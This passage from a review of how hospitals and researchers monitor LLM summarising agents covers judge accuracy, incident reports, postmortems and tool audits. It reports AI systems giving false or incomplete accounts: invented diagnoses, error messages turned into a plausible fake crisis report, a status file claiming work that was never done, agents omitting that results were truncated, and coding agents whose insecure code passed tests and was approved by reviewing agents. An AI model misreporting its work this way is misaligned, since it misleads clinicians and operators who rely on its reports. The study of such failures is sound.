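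Fox recommends collecting experts' comments on real notes and giving the judge the most relevant ones for each new note it checks. In the example of the holiday in Malawi, the judge might be given an earlier correction about travel and infection. He says that this worked much better than the conventional checker on the same notes, but he gives no figures and doesn't say whether the experts' comments came from the notes used in the test. If they did, the judge was given some of the answers. The idea is easy to try and deserves a test by someone independent, because Fox's company builds similar systems.

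Even a careful agreement study is usually too small to show whether a checker finds rare and dangerous errors. If 2% of summaries contain a serious error, a test set of 40 will contain about one. A checker could miss that one and still agree with the physicians on the other 39. To measure a sensitivity of about 80% to within 10 percentage points, a study needs about 61 summaries with serious errors. At a rate of 2%, experts would have to read about 3,000 summaries to find them. At ten minutes each, one reader would need roughly 500 hours, and adding a second reader would double the total.

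Clinicians spent 1,618 hours on VeriFact, so work on this scale is possible. But they judged statements about only 100 patients, and their verdicts don't distinguish a wrong date from a wrong drug. Planted errors would be quicker to collect, although checkers find them more easily than real ones.

Results from such a study would also apply mainly to the agent and records used in that study. All three main studies used notes from finished hospital stays or past visits, so a hospital would still have to measure its own checker's sensitivity on summaries written while the record is changing.

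## Observation of summarisation systems in hospital use

Hospitals that use summarising agents every day have begun to publish their monitoring results. Unlike the comparisons with clinicians, these results cover patients still under treatment and records that staff are still changing. But nobody has written reference answers in advance, so every error rate depends heavily on who or what looked for the errors.

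The fullest account is *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026), which describes ChatEHR, an assistant that Stanford Medicine built into its health-record system. It has two modes. An "automation" runs a fixed prompt on a fixed kind of data, for example to find patients who could move to a less intensive ward, and seven are in routine use. A chat window takes any question about a single patient. Stanford opened the chat window to about 7,000 doctors and other senior clinicians on 9 September 2025, provided they watched a training video. By the time of the paper, 1,075 people had become routine users.

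### What Stanford monitors in ChatEHR

Stanford monitors system integrity (whether the software runs), performance (whether its output is right) and impact (what staff do with the output). For system integrity, it logs the response time, the amount of text processed and any error code or timeout. The automations had run more than 7,500 jobs with few errors, but these logs don't show when a job runs normally and produces wrong output.

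A second integrity check can catch some silent failures. Each automation has a gold-standard set of cases, each containing the patient's identifier, the part of the record used, the prompt and an answer that clinicians approved. The team periodically extracts some of these patients' records again and compares them with the stored copies, which requires neither an LLM judge nor an expert. For example, if the laboratory renamed its category for biopsies and the query stopped finding them, the new extract would be missing biopsies that appear in the stored copies.

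Re-extraction reveals only faults that affect the patients in the set. If the laboratory used the new category only for new results, an admission from last year would still match its stored copy, so the set needs recent patients too. Shah and colleagues don't say how often they repeat the extraction or how many faults it has caught.

To check performance, the team reruns an automation's gold-standard set whenever a supplier updates or withdraws a model, and uses the scores to decide which model to switch to. In the pilots, the team stored the date range of the data with each case, because otherwise a rerun a year later would include another year of notes and the approved answer might no longer be correct. Clinicians also mark the automations' suggestions as right or wrong during their normal work, and the team adds these verdicts to the set.

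Clinicians agreed with 81% of the suggestions from an automation that looks for patients suitable for hospice care, and with 77.9% from one that looks for surgical patients who need joint care from a second team. Both figures measure precision. They do not show how many suitable patients the automations missed, because clinicians could assess only the suggestions they received. The automation for transfers to a less intensive ward saves staff about 120 chart reviews a day, but it has no performance figure because it went live before the team collected this feedback consistently.

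A gold-standard set can't cover the chat window, where users may ask anything, so the team sorts the logged questions by type of task and looks for errors in the common types. Summaries were the most common, at about 30% of queries.

Users of the chat window choose the data sources and time range from a menu before asking their first question. When the model can't find an answer, it has standing instructions to say that the information is either absent or may be outside the chosen range. If a doctor chooses a range that starts after a biopsy, the summary will omit the biopsy even if the model makes no mistake. Shah and colleagues list the handling of time among the problems they haven't solved.

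One of Stanford's early pilots suggests that summarising patient records isn't easy even when they cover a short period. An agent drafted end-of-shift summaries for nurses using only data from that shift, including medications, measurements and nurses' observation charts. Six nurses assessed the drafts for correctness, completeness, conciseness and harm, and only one-eighth were usable. In another pilot, at an ear, nose and throat clinic, the agent summarised a year of notes for each of 29 patients, and two-thirds of the summaries were usable.

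The pilots had different readers and different criteria, so the gap between their results doesn't measure the effect of the time frame. A draft can also be unusable because it is too long. The paper doesn't break down what was wrong with the nurses' drafts, but it reports that those drafts needed a lot of work on the prompt and on the data supplied to the model. Monitoring for error codes would not have revealed any of this, since an unusable draft can arrive as promptly as a good one.

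### Unsupported claims in ChatEHR's summaries

To check summaries from the chat window, the team adapted VeriFact, the system that compares claims with the patient's record. Their version cuts each summary into overlapping passages of 500 characters and retrieves up to 200 similar passages from the record. Gemini 2.5 Pro then decides whether the record supports every clinically relevant fact in the passage, and a further prompt sorts the unsupported facts into hallucinations and inaccuracies. The team ran this check on a month of the pilot and again after the general launch:

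| | July 2025 | 9 September to 1 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations checked | 1,137 | 1,649 (a 10% sample) |
| Summaries in them | 447 | 719 |
| Hallucinations per summary | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Inaccuracies per summary | 1.75 | 1.60 |
| Summaries with at most one unsupported claim | 44% | about 50% |

After launch, summaries averaged 2.33 unsupported claims, but the errors were unevenly spread. Half of the summaries had at most one, so the other half must have averaged at least 3.7. Scaling up from the sample gives about 7,200 summaries in 12 weeks and, if the judge was accurate, more than 16,000 unsupported claims.

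Inaccuracies, which distort a fact, outnumbered hallucinations, which invent one, by about two to one. When the team read through errors from July, they mostly found events in the wrong order, confused laboratory values or vital signs, actions credited to the wrong person, and wrong conclusions about the overall plan, such as describing tests for a lung problem as tests for a heart problem. The old creatinine value in the invented summary would be a similar error.

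Shah and colleagues do not report that clinicians checked the judge's verdicts, so those verdicts may be wrong. The judge's instructions could make the count too high or too low. They treat a fact as unsupported if a reader would need outside medical knowledge to infer it, so some sound clinical shorthand probably counts as an error. But the judge gives only one verdict and a one- or two-sentence explanation for each passage, so it may merge several faults into one. It also compares the summary with the full record, so it could accept October's creatinine as supported even if the user had asked only about this week.

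The count doesn't reflect severity either. The judge is instructed to rate the possible harm from 1 (none) to 5 (death), but the paper doesn't report the ratings. It also doesn't report any omissions, which claim checking can't find.

Unsupported claims fell slightly between July and the autumn, from 2.49 to 2.33 per summary. Shah and colleagues don't credit their monitoring with the drop, and they would have little basis for doing so. The July users were about 150 people testing the tool, while the later users came from the whole organisation and may have asked for different things. The summaries may also have become shorter, which would reduce the number of errors in each, but the paper gives no lengths.

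The drop may also be due to chance. If errors per summary have a standard deviation of about 3, which is plausible for such an uneven spread, two samples of these sizes would differ by at least 0.16 in more than a third of comparisons even if nothing had changed. Stanford could test for an improvement by running the old and new versions on the same stored requests and scoring both with the same judge.

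### What users report

Only about 5% of ChatEHR's users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and about two-thirds of their ratings are positive. The positive share varies by task, from 72.6% for summarising a patient's history to 95.6% for identifying barriers to discharge. These differences help a team decide where to look first, but they can't be converted into error rates because users don't report faults they haven't noticed.

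In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of written comments on chart summaries from a tool now spreading across the United States. Most comments were positive, though inaccuracies were common. The physicians mentioned missing or confusing information more often than hallucinations. One summary described a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, as severe when it was moderate, which could lead a doctor to choose the wrong treatment.

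The true number of omissions is probably higher, although physicians who know the patient may be better able than outside reviewers to notice what is missing.

### The MedAgentBrief pilot

Stanford's pilot of MedAgentBrief also relied on physicians who knew their patients to check the drafts. Grolleau and colleagues had developed this note-by-note drafting procedure on old cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro started from the admission note and the latest progress note, and added citations in the final check. Every night from August to October 2025, the system produced drafts for patients on one general medical unit and emailed them to 11 attending physicians, who could choose whether to use them.

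In ten weeks, the system produced 1,274 summaries covering 384 discharges, according to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*. The physicians used its text in 57% of the discharges. They also rated 100 summaries as they stood before any editing:

| Physicians' finding | Summaries (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Omission | 25 |
| Inaccuracy | 20 |
| Hallucination | 2 |
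| No potential for harm | 88 |
| Likely to cause moderate harm | 1 |

Two independent investigators reviewed the summary with the moderate rating and decided that it posed no risk. The physicians reported no potential for severe harm. Stanford University (2026) announced that the study, published in *JAMA Network Open*, had shown the summaries to be safe. But 100 ratings are too few to establish that, because even if 3% of the summaries could have caused severe harm, a random sample of 100 would contain no such summaries about one time in 20.

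The sample wasn't random, either. Physicians rated 40% of the summaries they had used (88 ratings) but only 7% of those they hadn't (12 ratings). A physician might discard a draft because it is full of mistakes, and the study has the least information about such drafts. Physicians might also discard a good draft because they had already written their own, so the size of the bias is unknown.

Most of the omissions were plans for stable long-term conditions, doubts about the diagnosis, or details that the summary mentioned but didn't emphasise enough. The study describes the omissions as identifiable during physician review. This is close to circular, because the study counted only omissions that a physician had identified.

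The pilot also gives a reason to be wary of users' impressions. More than 65% of the physicians thought the tool saved them time, and nearly a third put the saving at over 15 minutes per summary, but the record system's logs showed a saving of 2.9 minutes, which was not statistically significant. The average burnout score fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale of 0 to 4, although individual scores rose for two of the ten physicians who answered the survey. The study had no control group.

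It is tempting to compare the hallucinations in 2% of MedAgentBrief's summaries with ChatEHR's 0.73 per summary and conclude that the first tool is over 30 times better. But the two studies measured different things:

| | ChatEHR | MedAgentBrief |
|---|---|---|
| Material summarised | Whatever the user selected, up to many years of records | Notes from one hospital stay |
| Who looked for errors | An LLM judge that compared each passage with the record | The physicians who received the drafts |
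| Summaries checked | All those in a 10% sample of conversations | 100 that physicians rated |
| What the rate counts | Errors per summary | Summaries with at least one error |
| Omissions | Not counted | 25% |

Even on the same scale, the two systems' error rates differ widely. The judge flagged two or more unsupported claims in about half of ChatEHR's summaries, while physicians reported an inaccuracy or a hallucination in at most 22% of MedAgentBrief's. MedAgentBrief may really be more accurate, since it does one narrow task and checks its own draft. But the judge may have raised false alarms, and busy physicians may have missed errors that a passage-by-passage comparison would have caught. Applying ChatEHR's judge to the 1,274 drafts would help separate these explanations.

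### Duke's check of its automated judge

Duke Health, a hospital system in North Carolina, checked some of its judge's verdicts. Its tool, Scout, searches a patient's record and attaches a citation to each claim in its answer. *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout* (Gao, Balu and colleagues) reports a test with 20 clinicians on 70 patient cases from seven specialties. Each clinician did five cases with Scout and five without. Tasks took 37.6% less time with Scout, and senior physicians who didn't know which method the clinician had used rated the results at least as accurate, complete and relevant as those produced without it. The clinicians were told to verify Scout's work, so these ratings apply to the clinician and the tool together.

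The researchers then had GPT-4.1 check Scout's own output for the 70 cases against the records, using a method adapted from VeriFact and prompts written for a similar tool. It found an average of 0.38 hallucinations and 0.34 inaccuracies per output, and found neither in 67% of outputs. It rated none of the errors as likely to cause moderate harm or worse.

To test the judge, they checked all 187 claims in five of the outputs by hand:

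| Judge's verdict | Reviewers found support | Reviewers found no proper support | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 170 | 0 | 170 |
| Unsupported | 11 | 6 | 17 |

Only 6 of the 17 flags were justified, a precision of 35%. Two of those six claims were true but lacked the right citation. The other four were real errors, including outdated information that newer notes contradicted, the same kind of fault as listing a stopped drug as current. In several of the false alarms, Scout had cited the right evidence, but the judge failed to find it. In others, the judge flagged a fair paraphrase or the absence of something the user hadn't asked for.

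The judge passed 94% of good claims (170 of 181), but these five outputs averaged 37 claims each, so it still raised about two false flags per output, enough to be a nuisance. The five outputs had more flags than usual, averaging 3.4 each compared with 0.73 across all 70, so the precision might be different in the rest.

Gao and colleagues point out that the judge caught every unsupported claim in the sample, which is encouraging, but there were only six. Although none of the 170 claims the judge passed was unsupported, the true share of unsupported claims among those it passes could still be as high as 1.8%, or about three in 170. At that rate, the judge would catch only about two-thirds of unsupported claims.

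If ChatEHR's judge were no more precise than Duke's, the 2.33 unsupported claims it counted per summary would fall to about 0.8. The two teams used different judges on different summaries, and five patients are a small sample on which to base any correction. Still, the result makes it hard to treat an unchecked judge's count as an error rate.

During the trial, Duke also let other staff use Scout in their ordinary work. Over about three months, 213 people submitted 6,641 requests and rated the answers to 277 of them, or 4.2%. They gave 62.5% of these answers a 4 or 5 out of 5. The 4.2% feedback rate is similar to Stanford's, although Stanford counted users and Duke counted requests. The judge's error rates come from the 70 trial cases, so they don't describe everyday use.

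### Defects that testing found at Duke

*Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) follows Scout through 11 months of wider use. By early August 2026, it had been used by 2,635 people for 80,465 tasks on 37,002 patients' records. Most of the data concern adoption, cost and the kinds of request, but the paper also describes two silent failures in unusual detail.

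In April 2026, clinicians testing a discharge-summary prompt noticed that the model sometimes misread doses described in prose and added them up. This mistake would turn "prednisone 20 mg, then 10 mg from Friday" into a dose of 30 mg, for example. The summaries looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew how doctors write about doses could spot the error. The team changed the prompt to make the model copy medication details word for word and to forbid it from calculating doses. They later added the rule to Scout's general instructions, which protected all other users.

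No faulty output from this test reached a patient's chart. But several hundred people had been using Scout since the previous September, and many of them could have asked about medication before the general fix in June. Scout logs every request and response, so the team could search for affected answers, but the paper doesn't report that they did.

The other fault, found in May, was in the software around the model. Scout sends a second agent, or subagent, to collect evidence, and a check confirmed that it had found some. The check ran only once, when the subagent finished its turn. If the subagent began to return evidence and then failed, Scout could in principle write its answer with no evidence. The team moved the check to just before the answer and added two tests that every new version must pass. A rule can completely prevent this failure, but catching the dose error required a reader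 who understood the sentence.

Duke has since tied the amount of checking to the number of people who use a saved prompt. Anyone can save a prompt for personal use but must check each answer. Sharing it with up to about five people requires testing it on at least five patients, with a success rate above 85% for accuracy, completeness and relevance. For 6 to 20 people, a team must evaluate at least 30 runs. For general release, the prompt also needs central approval and continuing automated fact-checking.

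These thresholds are a sensible filter but weak evidence of safety. With five patients, a success rate above 85% requires all five to succeed, yet a prompt that fails 45% of the time would pass about once in 20 attempts. Thirty successes in a row would still be compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10%. Only 2 of the 752 saved prompts had completed approval for general release, the only stage for which the framework requires continuing automated checks. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has independently validated the thresholds.

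They also report a change to Scout's time frames that might deserve its own check. Until May 2026, users could search a patient's whole history by choosing a single option, and 31.7% of that month's tasks did so. These searches had a median cost of $1.51, compared with $0.13 for searches of the last 30 days. Duke phased the option out by July and replaced it with a two-year window, although users can still enter earlier dates by hand. The two-year window would leave out the original entry for the invented patient who had a severe penicillin reaction in 2009. The paper reports the change's effect on cost but not on omissions.

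### A summarising tool at seven hospitals

A preprint by Bodanki, Capone and colleagues examines Epic IP Insights, a summarising tool built into Epic's record system, at a group of seven hospitals. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), a post on a digital health company's blog, gives the main results. The tool produced 706 summaries for 445 patient encounters, and on average it drew on 5.8% of the available notes.

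The researchers built an automated detector that splits summaries into single facts. They developed it on 30 summaries and tested it on another 5, where its verdicts matched physicians' on 96.95% of 295 facts. In the remaining 671 summaries, it flagged 11.79% of 40,452 facts, or about seven per summary.

The error rate is less certain than the agreement rate suggests. The detector and the physicians disagreed on nine facts. If the same pattern held in the other summaries, the true error rate would be roughly 9% if all nine were false alarms and about 15% if all nine were missed errors. Five summaries are also too few to represent the other 671. Yesil Science calls the flagged facts "fabricated", but Duke's 11 false alarms show that an automated flag doesn't prove a fact was invented.

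Yesil Science concludes from the 5.8% figure that the tool ignored over 94% of the record. That is true of the number of notes but not necessarily of the information, because so much text is copied that a few recent notes can contain most of it. The risk is that the tool misses a fact that appears only once, such as a biopsy mentioned in a single procedure note. Neither the share of notes nor the detector's flags show how often this happened.

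In the study, researchers compared 385 pairs of summaries, each made up of an original and a version the tool had regenerated. Only 37.9% of the pairs had the same meaning, so the facts a doctor saw often depended on which version was on the screen. Other hospitals could run this simple test without a correct summary to compare against. A disagreement about a drug or a diagnosis would be a good reason to check the patient's record. Agreement would be much weaker evidence that a summary is accurate, because a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

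In the study's survey, 97.8% of clinicians found the tool easy to use, and 45.9% were comfortable relying on it with little verification. Yesil Science takes the second figure as a sign of distrust, but it could equally indicate too much trust, given how many facts the detector flagged.

### Whether patients were safer

None of these hospitals has shown that its agent, or its monitoring of the agent, made patients safer. Stanford's impact measures record what staff did next. Of the patients whom ChatEHR flagged for hospice care and a clinician confirmed, 20% then received a referral, and the surgical co-management service saw half of its confirmed candidates. These figures are useful signs that staff act on the output, but a referral may not help the patient. Stanford's estimate of the time the chat window saves is based on an assumed ten minutes per query.

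The MedAgentBrief physicians rated the harm an unedited draft could do, not what happened to patients after discharge. Yeh and colleagues state that their study didn't establish an effect on safety. They also don't have a complete series of incidents, so the number of known failures at Duke is uncertain.

The pilots did not include a comparison with similar patients whose doctors worked without the agent. Doctors also leave things out of their own summaries, so omissions in a quarter of the agent's drafts could be better or worse than usual practice. Comparing actual harm would require far more patients than these pilots had. If 2% of patients suffered a serious medication error after discharge, and a monitored agent cut that to 1.5%, a trial would need about 10,800 discharges in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, whereas the MedAgentBrief pilot had 384 in total.

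## Incident reports, postmortems and audits

A trial with more than 20,000 discharges would take years, so for now hospitals learn about harm mainly from individual cases. An incident report can show how a false statement got past every person and program that might have stopped it, but it can't provide an error rate.

### A false diagnosis in a London patient's record

In 2025, a healthy man in his mid-twenties in London received a letter inviting him to an annual eye screening for people with diabetes, which he had never had. Nolan (2025) reviewed the man's records and reported the case for *Fortune* in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*. The false diagnosis came from a summary written by Annie, an AI tool that Anima Health supplies to general practices for processing incoming documents.

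The summary appeared in his record around the time he went to hospital with severe tonsillitis, but didn't mention it. It described chest pain and shortness of breath, probably from heart disease, and type 2 diabetes diagnosed late the previous year, and listed several drugs with their doses. None of this was true. The document it supposedly summarised came from "Health Hospital" at 456 Care Road, "Health City", with a postcode that doesn't exist.

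A staff member assigned to review such summaries noticed the mistake and started correcting it. According to Matthew Noble, a doctor who spoke for the NHS, the reviewer was then distracted and saved the original version instead of the corrected one. The false diagnosis entered the record and apparently led to the screening invitation. The patient assumed the letter was a clerical error. At a routine blood test the next day, a nurse questioned the diagnosis and went through the record with him.

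Noble called this a one-off human error and stressed that Annie only suggests codes and a summary, which a person must review before filing. Another NHS employee told Nolan that such human errors are fairly inevitable if the AI produces completely inaccurate summaries. Anima Health did not answer Nolan's questions. Long before the incident, the company had warned in its *Release notes* (2023) that Annie's summaries of patients' own requests could contain false information, and had told users to check them against an older type of report.

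The two accounts of the cause are compatible. Noble explains how a false summary got into the record, and the employee explains why a false summary existed in the first place. Neither explains why Annie wrote it. The address looks like placeholder text from a sample letter, so Annie may have processed a test document, or it may have received nothing readable and made up a summary. Only a stored copy of the input and the trace could settle this.

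A fixed rule that checked the sender against a list of real hospitals would have rejected the summary. The software could also have warned the reviewer before saving a version without the corrections. Because Annie was a low-risk (Class I) medical device, it could only be used with human review of its output, and that review failed.

The error came to light because it triggered a letter to the patient, the one person certain to know it was false, whereas a missing biopsy would trigger no letter. The nurse also had good reason to doubt that a healthy man in his twenties had diabetes and heart disease, but the same entry might look ordinary in a 70-year-old's record. Nolan doesn't say how long the entry had been in the record, or whether the practice searched other patients' records for similar summaries, so it isn't clear how anyone knew the case was a one-off.

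Similar faults have since turned up in AI scribes, which write notes from consultations. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Healthwatch England, which represents patients, found scribes making both kinds of error. Twenty-seven of these products are in use, and none is regulated as a medical device.

Audits can find errors before a patient notices them. Ontario's auditor general reviewed tests in which 20 vendors' AI scribes, all already approved by the province, each processed two simulated consultations. *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* reports that every vendor's scribe had a problem with accuracy or completeness in at least one test. Nine invented patient information, 12 recorded information incorrectly and 17 missed key details about mental health. Omissions were again the most widespread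 fault, but these figures count vendors rather than notes, so they don't give an error rate.

### Eight weeks of postmortems

A postmortem is an investigation of a past failure, usually by the people who run the system. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) analyses 22 postmortems from one system, a personal assistant that Wu built and uses. The assistant runs about 40 scheduled jobs on one computer, calls language models from eight providers, and sends Wu digests and answers over WhatsApp and Discord. By the end of the study, it had 4,286 software tests and 827 further checks of its configuration and behaviour.

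Wu counted incidents between 9 April and 2 June 2026 that reached the live system, went unnoticed for a time while every automatic indicator looked normal, and had a completed postmortem. Before fixing anything, Wu had to trace the whole chain of causes and identify the trigger that started the failure, the amplifier that spread it, and the concealer that kept it hidden. Wu adopted this procedure after the second incident and had to reconstruct the first two.

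Wu sorted the incidents by how the error escaped notice:

| Class | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The operating system or another program behaves unexpectedly | 1 | A command that worked on the development machine didn't exist on the live one |
| The design rests on a wrong assumption | 4 | A program looked for a file in three wrong places and ran unfiltered for five days |
| The error message gets lost or loses its meaning | 5 | A used-up quota reached the owner only as "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" |
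| A model turns an error into a plausible story | 4 | The owner received a report about a crisis that didn't exist |
| Somebody skips a step, or a diagnostic tool can't see the fault | 8 | A new daily job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule |

Wu and Claude did the sorting without an independent annotator. Claude had also helped to build the system and write the postmortems, and it drafted the paper. The postmortems and code are public, so others can check the counts, but an outsider might have identified different causes.

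### From a malformed character to a false report

The invented crisis began in a nightly job that looks for themes across about 290 notes:

1. Some text collected from the web contained a malformed character, and the program stopped halfway through writing a request to a language model.
2. The receiving software rejected the incomplete request with the message "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
3. The program sent its log messages through the same channel as its results, so the next stage stored the error messages as if they were findings from the notes.
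4. A model that had instructions to connect the findings wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models.
5. The system sent the analysis to the owner as a routine digest.

The failure was loud at step 2 and became silent at step 3. Wu calls this kind of failure "fail-plausible". The most important repair was to send log messages through a separate channel, which took three characters of code.

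Two other incidents in this class happened in much the same way. In one, a system alert had been stored in the chat history as an ordinary message. When the owner asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model replied with invented instructions to change the computer's security settings. In the other, a model call failed and a simple backup program sent leftover headings as if they were a weekly review, while a status file recorded that the model had done the work.

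When a hospital agent's pathology search fails, the error text could end up in the field where results belong, and the agent might then write a fluent sentence about the pathology. A program can prevent this by checking each reply before the agent sees it and rejecting any that isn't in the format of a pathology result. Annie's "Health Hospital" may have had a similar origin, but nobody has published the evidence that would show it.

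### How long the failures lasted and who found them

The failures in Wu's study stayed silent for 13 hours to 60 days. In the shortest case, the agent wrote "task complete" in a file whose name the surrounding software treated specially. From then on, the model answered every message with a code word that the software removed before delivery, so the owner received nothing.

The 60-day failure was in a backup to an external disk. Wu ruled out six explanations before finding that the operating system was denying scheduled programs access to the disk. It was also blocking the diagnostic tools, which returned empty results that were recorded as normal. An agent that isn't permitted to read a patient's psychiatric notes could likewise receive an empty list and report that the patient has no psychiatric history. The search tool should therefore return different replies for "access denied" and "nothing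 found".

The true maximum may be longer than sixty days. Wu also describes 67 checks that ran no code because the program looked for it under the wrong label. They passed automatically "for months", although the paper's summary table lists this class of failure as lasting hours to days.

People reading the system's output found about 70% of the failures, for example by noticing that a digest looked shallow or that yesterday's analysis hadn't arrived. Software tests found almost none, largely because a fault that a test catches never becomes a silent incident and so isn't counted. Wu set aside 30 minutes a week to read the output as an ordinary user would, and this continued to find more than the automatic checks did.

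Wu also had a language model criticise the previous day's output. It found real faults, including a fabrication and two bugs in itself, but it also wrongly reported that a complete message had been cut off.

The 70% probably wouldn't carry over to a hospital. Wu designed the assistant and knew what its digests should contain, and a doctor who has just met a patient lacks that advantage. Wu acknowledges that an unusually attentive operator may have raised the figure. The more useful suggestion is that every incident report should state how long the failure went unnoticed and who noticed it. In the London case, we know who noticed the failure but not how long that took.

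### Stopping a repeat and catching the first case

Partway through the study, Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents to see whether the daily audit, as it stood before each one, could have caught it. Wu found no case in which it clearly could have, although in two cases it could have given a partial warning. In 12 of the 15, the audit had no check for that kind of problem.

Wu's choice of incidents almost guarantees the result of zero. An incident qualified only if every automatic indicator had looked normal, so the list excludes any fault the audit caught in time. This is like estimating a checker's sensitivity from only the errors it missed. To find out how many new faults the checks prevent, Wu would also need to count the faults they stopped.

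Wu added checks after these 15 incidents and also judged whether the checks would block the same class of failure in future. An incident counted as blocked if the new checks covered at least half of the problem, and 13 of the 15 (87%) met that standard. The paper doesn't say how many of the 13 were fully covered. The 87% is also Wu's assessment of Wu's own repairs. An observed rate would require counting how often the old faults came back and how often the checks stopped them.

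Wu also tested the checks directly by recreating ten known incidents and trying six new kinds of damage that the checks might miss. The checks caught all 16 only after Wu had filled gaps exposed by the first run. This kind of test is therefore useful for finding gaps, but it doesn't give a good estimate of how many remain.

Whether a fault came back depended on how widely Wu applied the repair. Two days after Wu fixed a missing line in one program, an automated editing tool introduced the same fault into eight others. When Wu turned a lesson into a scan of all the code, no recorded fault of that kind came back, although the scans had run for at most a few weeks. In the invented discharge case, a narrow repair would correct the medication search. Comparing the drugs in every summary with the stop orders would be broader, because it would catch the same fault even if a different search caused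 it.

A check can fail silently too, as the 67 empty ones did. Wu found them by planting a fault that one of them should have caught and seeing that the check still passed. Wu now requires this test for every new check, and a hospital could use its planted errors in the same way whenever it adds or changes a rule.

Blocking repeats doesn't necessarily reduce the total number of failures. Wu counted at least 28 silent failures within the 22 incidents, and they kept appearing in new forms at a roughly constant rate as the number of checks grew. Some came from repairs, such as a new function for retrying failed requests that silently stopped about 20 programs partway through. There might have been many more failures without the checks, but Wu had no second system for comparison. A hospital shouldn't take a falling number of repeated faults as evidence that the agent is becoming safer overall.

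### Data lost on the way to the agent

Another kind of audit looks for existing faults in tools before they cause an incident, rather than planting faults as an experiment might. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) audited ToolUniverse, a platform that connects agents to scientific databases. They didn't build the platform, so they had less at stake than Wu.

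An agent on ToolUniverse queries a database through a wrapper on the platform, which translates between the agent and the database's API (application programming interface). Either the wrapper or the API can drop information that a person would see on the database's website.

The audit began with a language model that read the documentation for 63 databases and other resources to find places where the website, API and wrapper seemed to differ. The model turned each suspected difference into questions for an agent. One question asked for the disorder score of every part of a particular protein and a list of all the fields returned, without hinting that anything might be missing. If the first answer showed the suspected fault, the team asked four more questions. A model judged the answers, and two of the authors then repeated and checked 198 test cases covering 15 of the databases.

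They confirmed 91 failures:

| Where the failure arose | Failures |
|---|---|
| API | 52 |
| Wrapper | 25 |
| Database itself, or the agent's interpretation | 11 |
| Undetermined | 3 |

The most common problem was missing data or fields, followed by faults in searching, filtering or ranking. The API for AMPSphere, a database of peptides that may kill microbes, leaves out the predicted activity of each peptide, although the website shows it. ClinVar, an archive of genetic variants, receives classifications from many laboratories. Its API marks which submissions count towards the overall classification, but the wrapper discards the marker, so the agent can't tell which ones count.

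The agent can turn missing data into a false claim. If an API returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records and the agent describes them as "the records", it implies that the list is complete. Singh and colleagues call this silent amplification. They found that the agent generally reported loud failures, such as a refused login, but often didn't mention that a list might be incomplete.

Singh and colleagues tested these 198 cases because the documentation suggested a fault, so the 46% failure rate (91 cases) isn't typical of tool calls in general, as they warn. They say in one place that they chose the 15 databases at random and in another that they chose them for their suspected failures. The split between the layers is also slightly uncertain, because one example of a wrapper fault is a function of the gene database KEGG that, according to the paper, the API doesn't offer either.

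The comparison with the website is the most useful part of the method for a hospital. If the pipeline's snapshot of the record comes through the same wrapper as the agent's data, both will lack the same fields, and the summary will match the snapshot despite the missing fields. To catch this, a team could compare what the agent's search returns with what a doctor sees on the screen for 20 patients. The sample should include patients with long records, where a limit on the number of results is most likely to matter.

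### Code that passes its tests but is insecure

Agents that write software can also produce work that passes every test and is still dangerous. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave 150 security tasks to seven agent frameworks (programs that coordinate one or more model-based agents). Some tasks were to rewrite insecure code securely, and others were to repair a known weakness in real software. All seven used GPT-4o-mini, which newer models have long since replaced, and together they produced 1,030 usable results.

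Each result went through four levels of checking:

1. Is the code valid Python?
2. Does it pass the available functional tests?
3. Does a program that scans code for security faults find a serious one?
4. Does a scoring formula suggest that an attacker could exploit it?

The formula checks for combinations such as user input reaching a command that can run other programs. A result that passed the first two levels but failed either of the others was a suspected silent failure. Manual review confirmed 170 of the 252 suspected failures, including 39 where the agent had added a relevant but incomplete defence.

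In one task, the original code inserted outside input into a command and ran it, so an attacker could add their own commands. The agent limited the length of the input and renamed some variables but left the dangerous call in place. The tests passed because they used only harmless input. A summarising agent could pass for the same reason if no patient in its gold-standard set had ever stopped a drug.

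Bai and colleagues sorted the 170 failures by what the agent had done wrong:

| Type | Share | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 48.2% | The agent left out a protection that the task required |
| Introduction | 30.6% | The agent added a weakness that wasn't in the original code |
| Inadequacy | 21.2% | The agent added a protection that an attacker could get around |

In about half of the omissions, the agent kept a dangerous call that was already in the code it received, much like copying an outdated dose from an old note. The inadequate protections had the highest average risk score, though the score comes from a rough formula and not from actual attacks.

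Four of the frameworks divide the work between several agents, sometimes including a reviewer. In one case, the planning agent omitted the requirement that a program read files only from a permitted folder. The programming agent followed the plan, and the reviewing agent approved the code after checking whether it worked. The three most common failure patterns account for 87 of the 115 failures in these frameworks, and all three included a reviewing agent that missed the problem.

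The study shows that reviewing agents can miss security faults, but not how often they do. If a reviewer found a fault and the programming agent fixed it, the final code was clean and was not counted among the 170. The reviewing agents also used the same model as the programming agents, which may have made them more likely to miss the same faults.

The 170 failures make up 16.5% of the results, but this isn't a general failure rate either, because Bai and colleagues chose the later tasks to look for particular kinds of failure. They also manually reviewed only code that the scanner or the formula had flagged, so nobody looked for weaknesses that both had missed. The confirmed cases also depend somewhat on judgement. A second reviewer independently assessed 35 cases and reached the same verdict as the first on 28.

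### Estimating how many failures nobody found

None of these investigations can count failures that nobody found. Wu's list leaves out any that were still silent when the study ended, and those may include the longest-lasting ones. A hospital that collects only incident reports also misses failures that nobody noticed.

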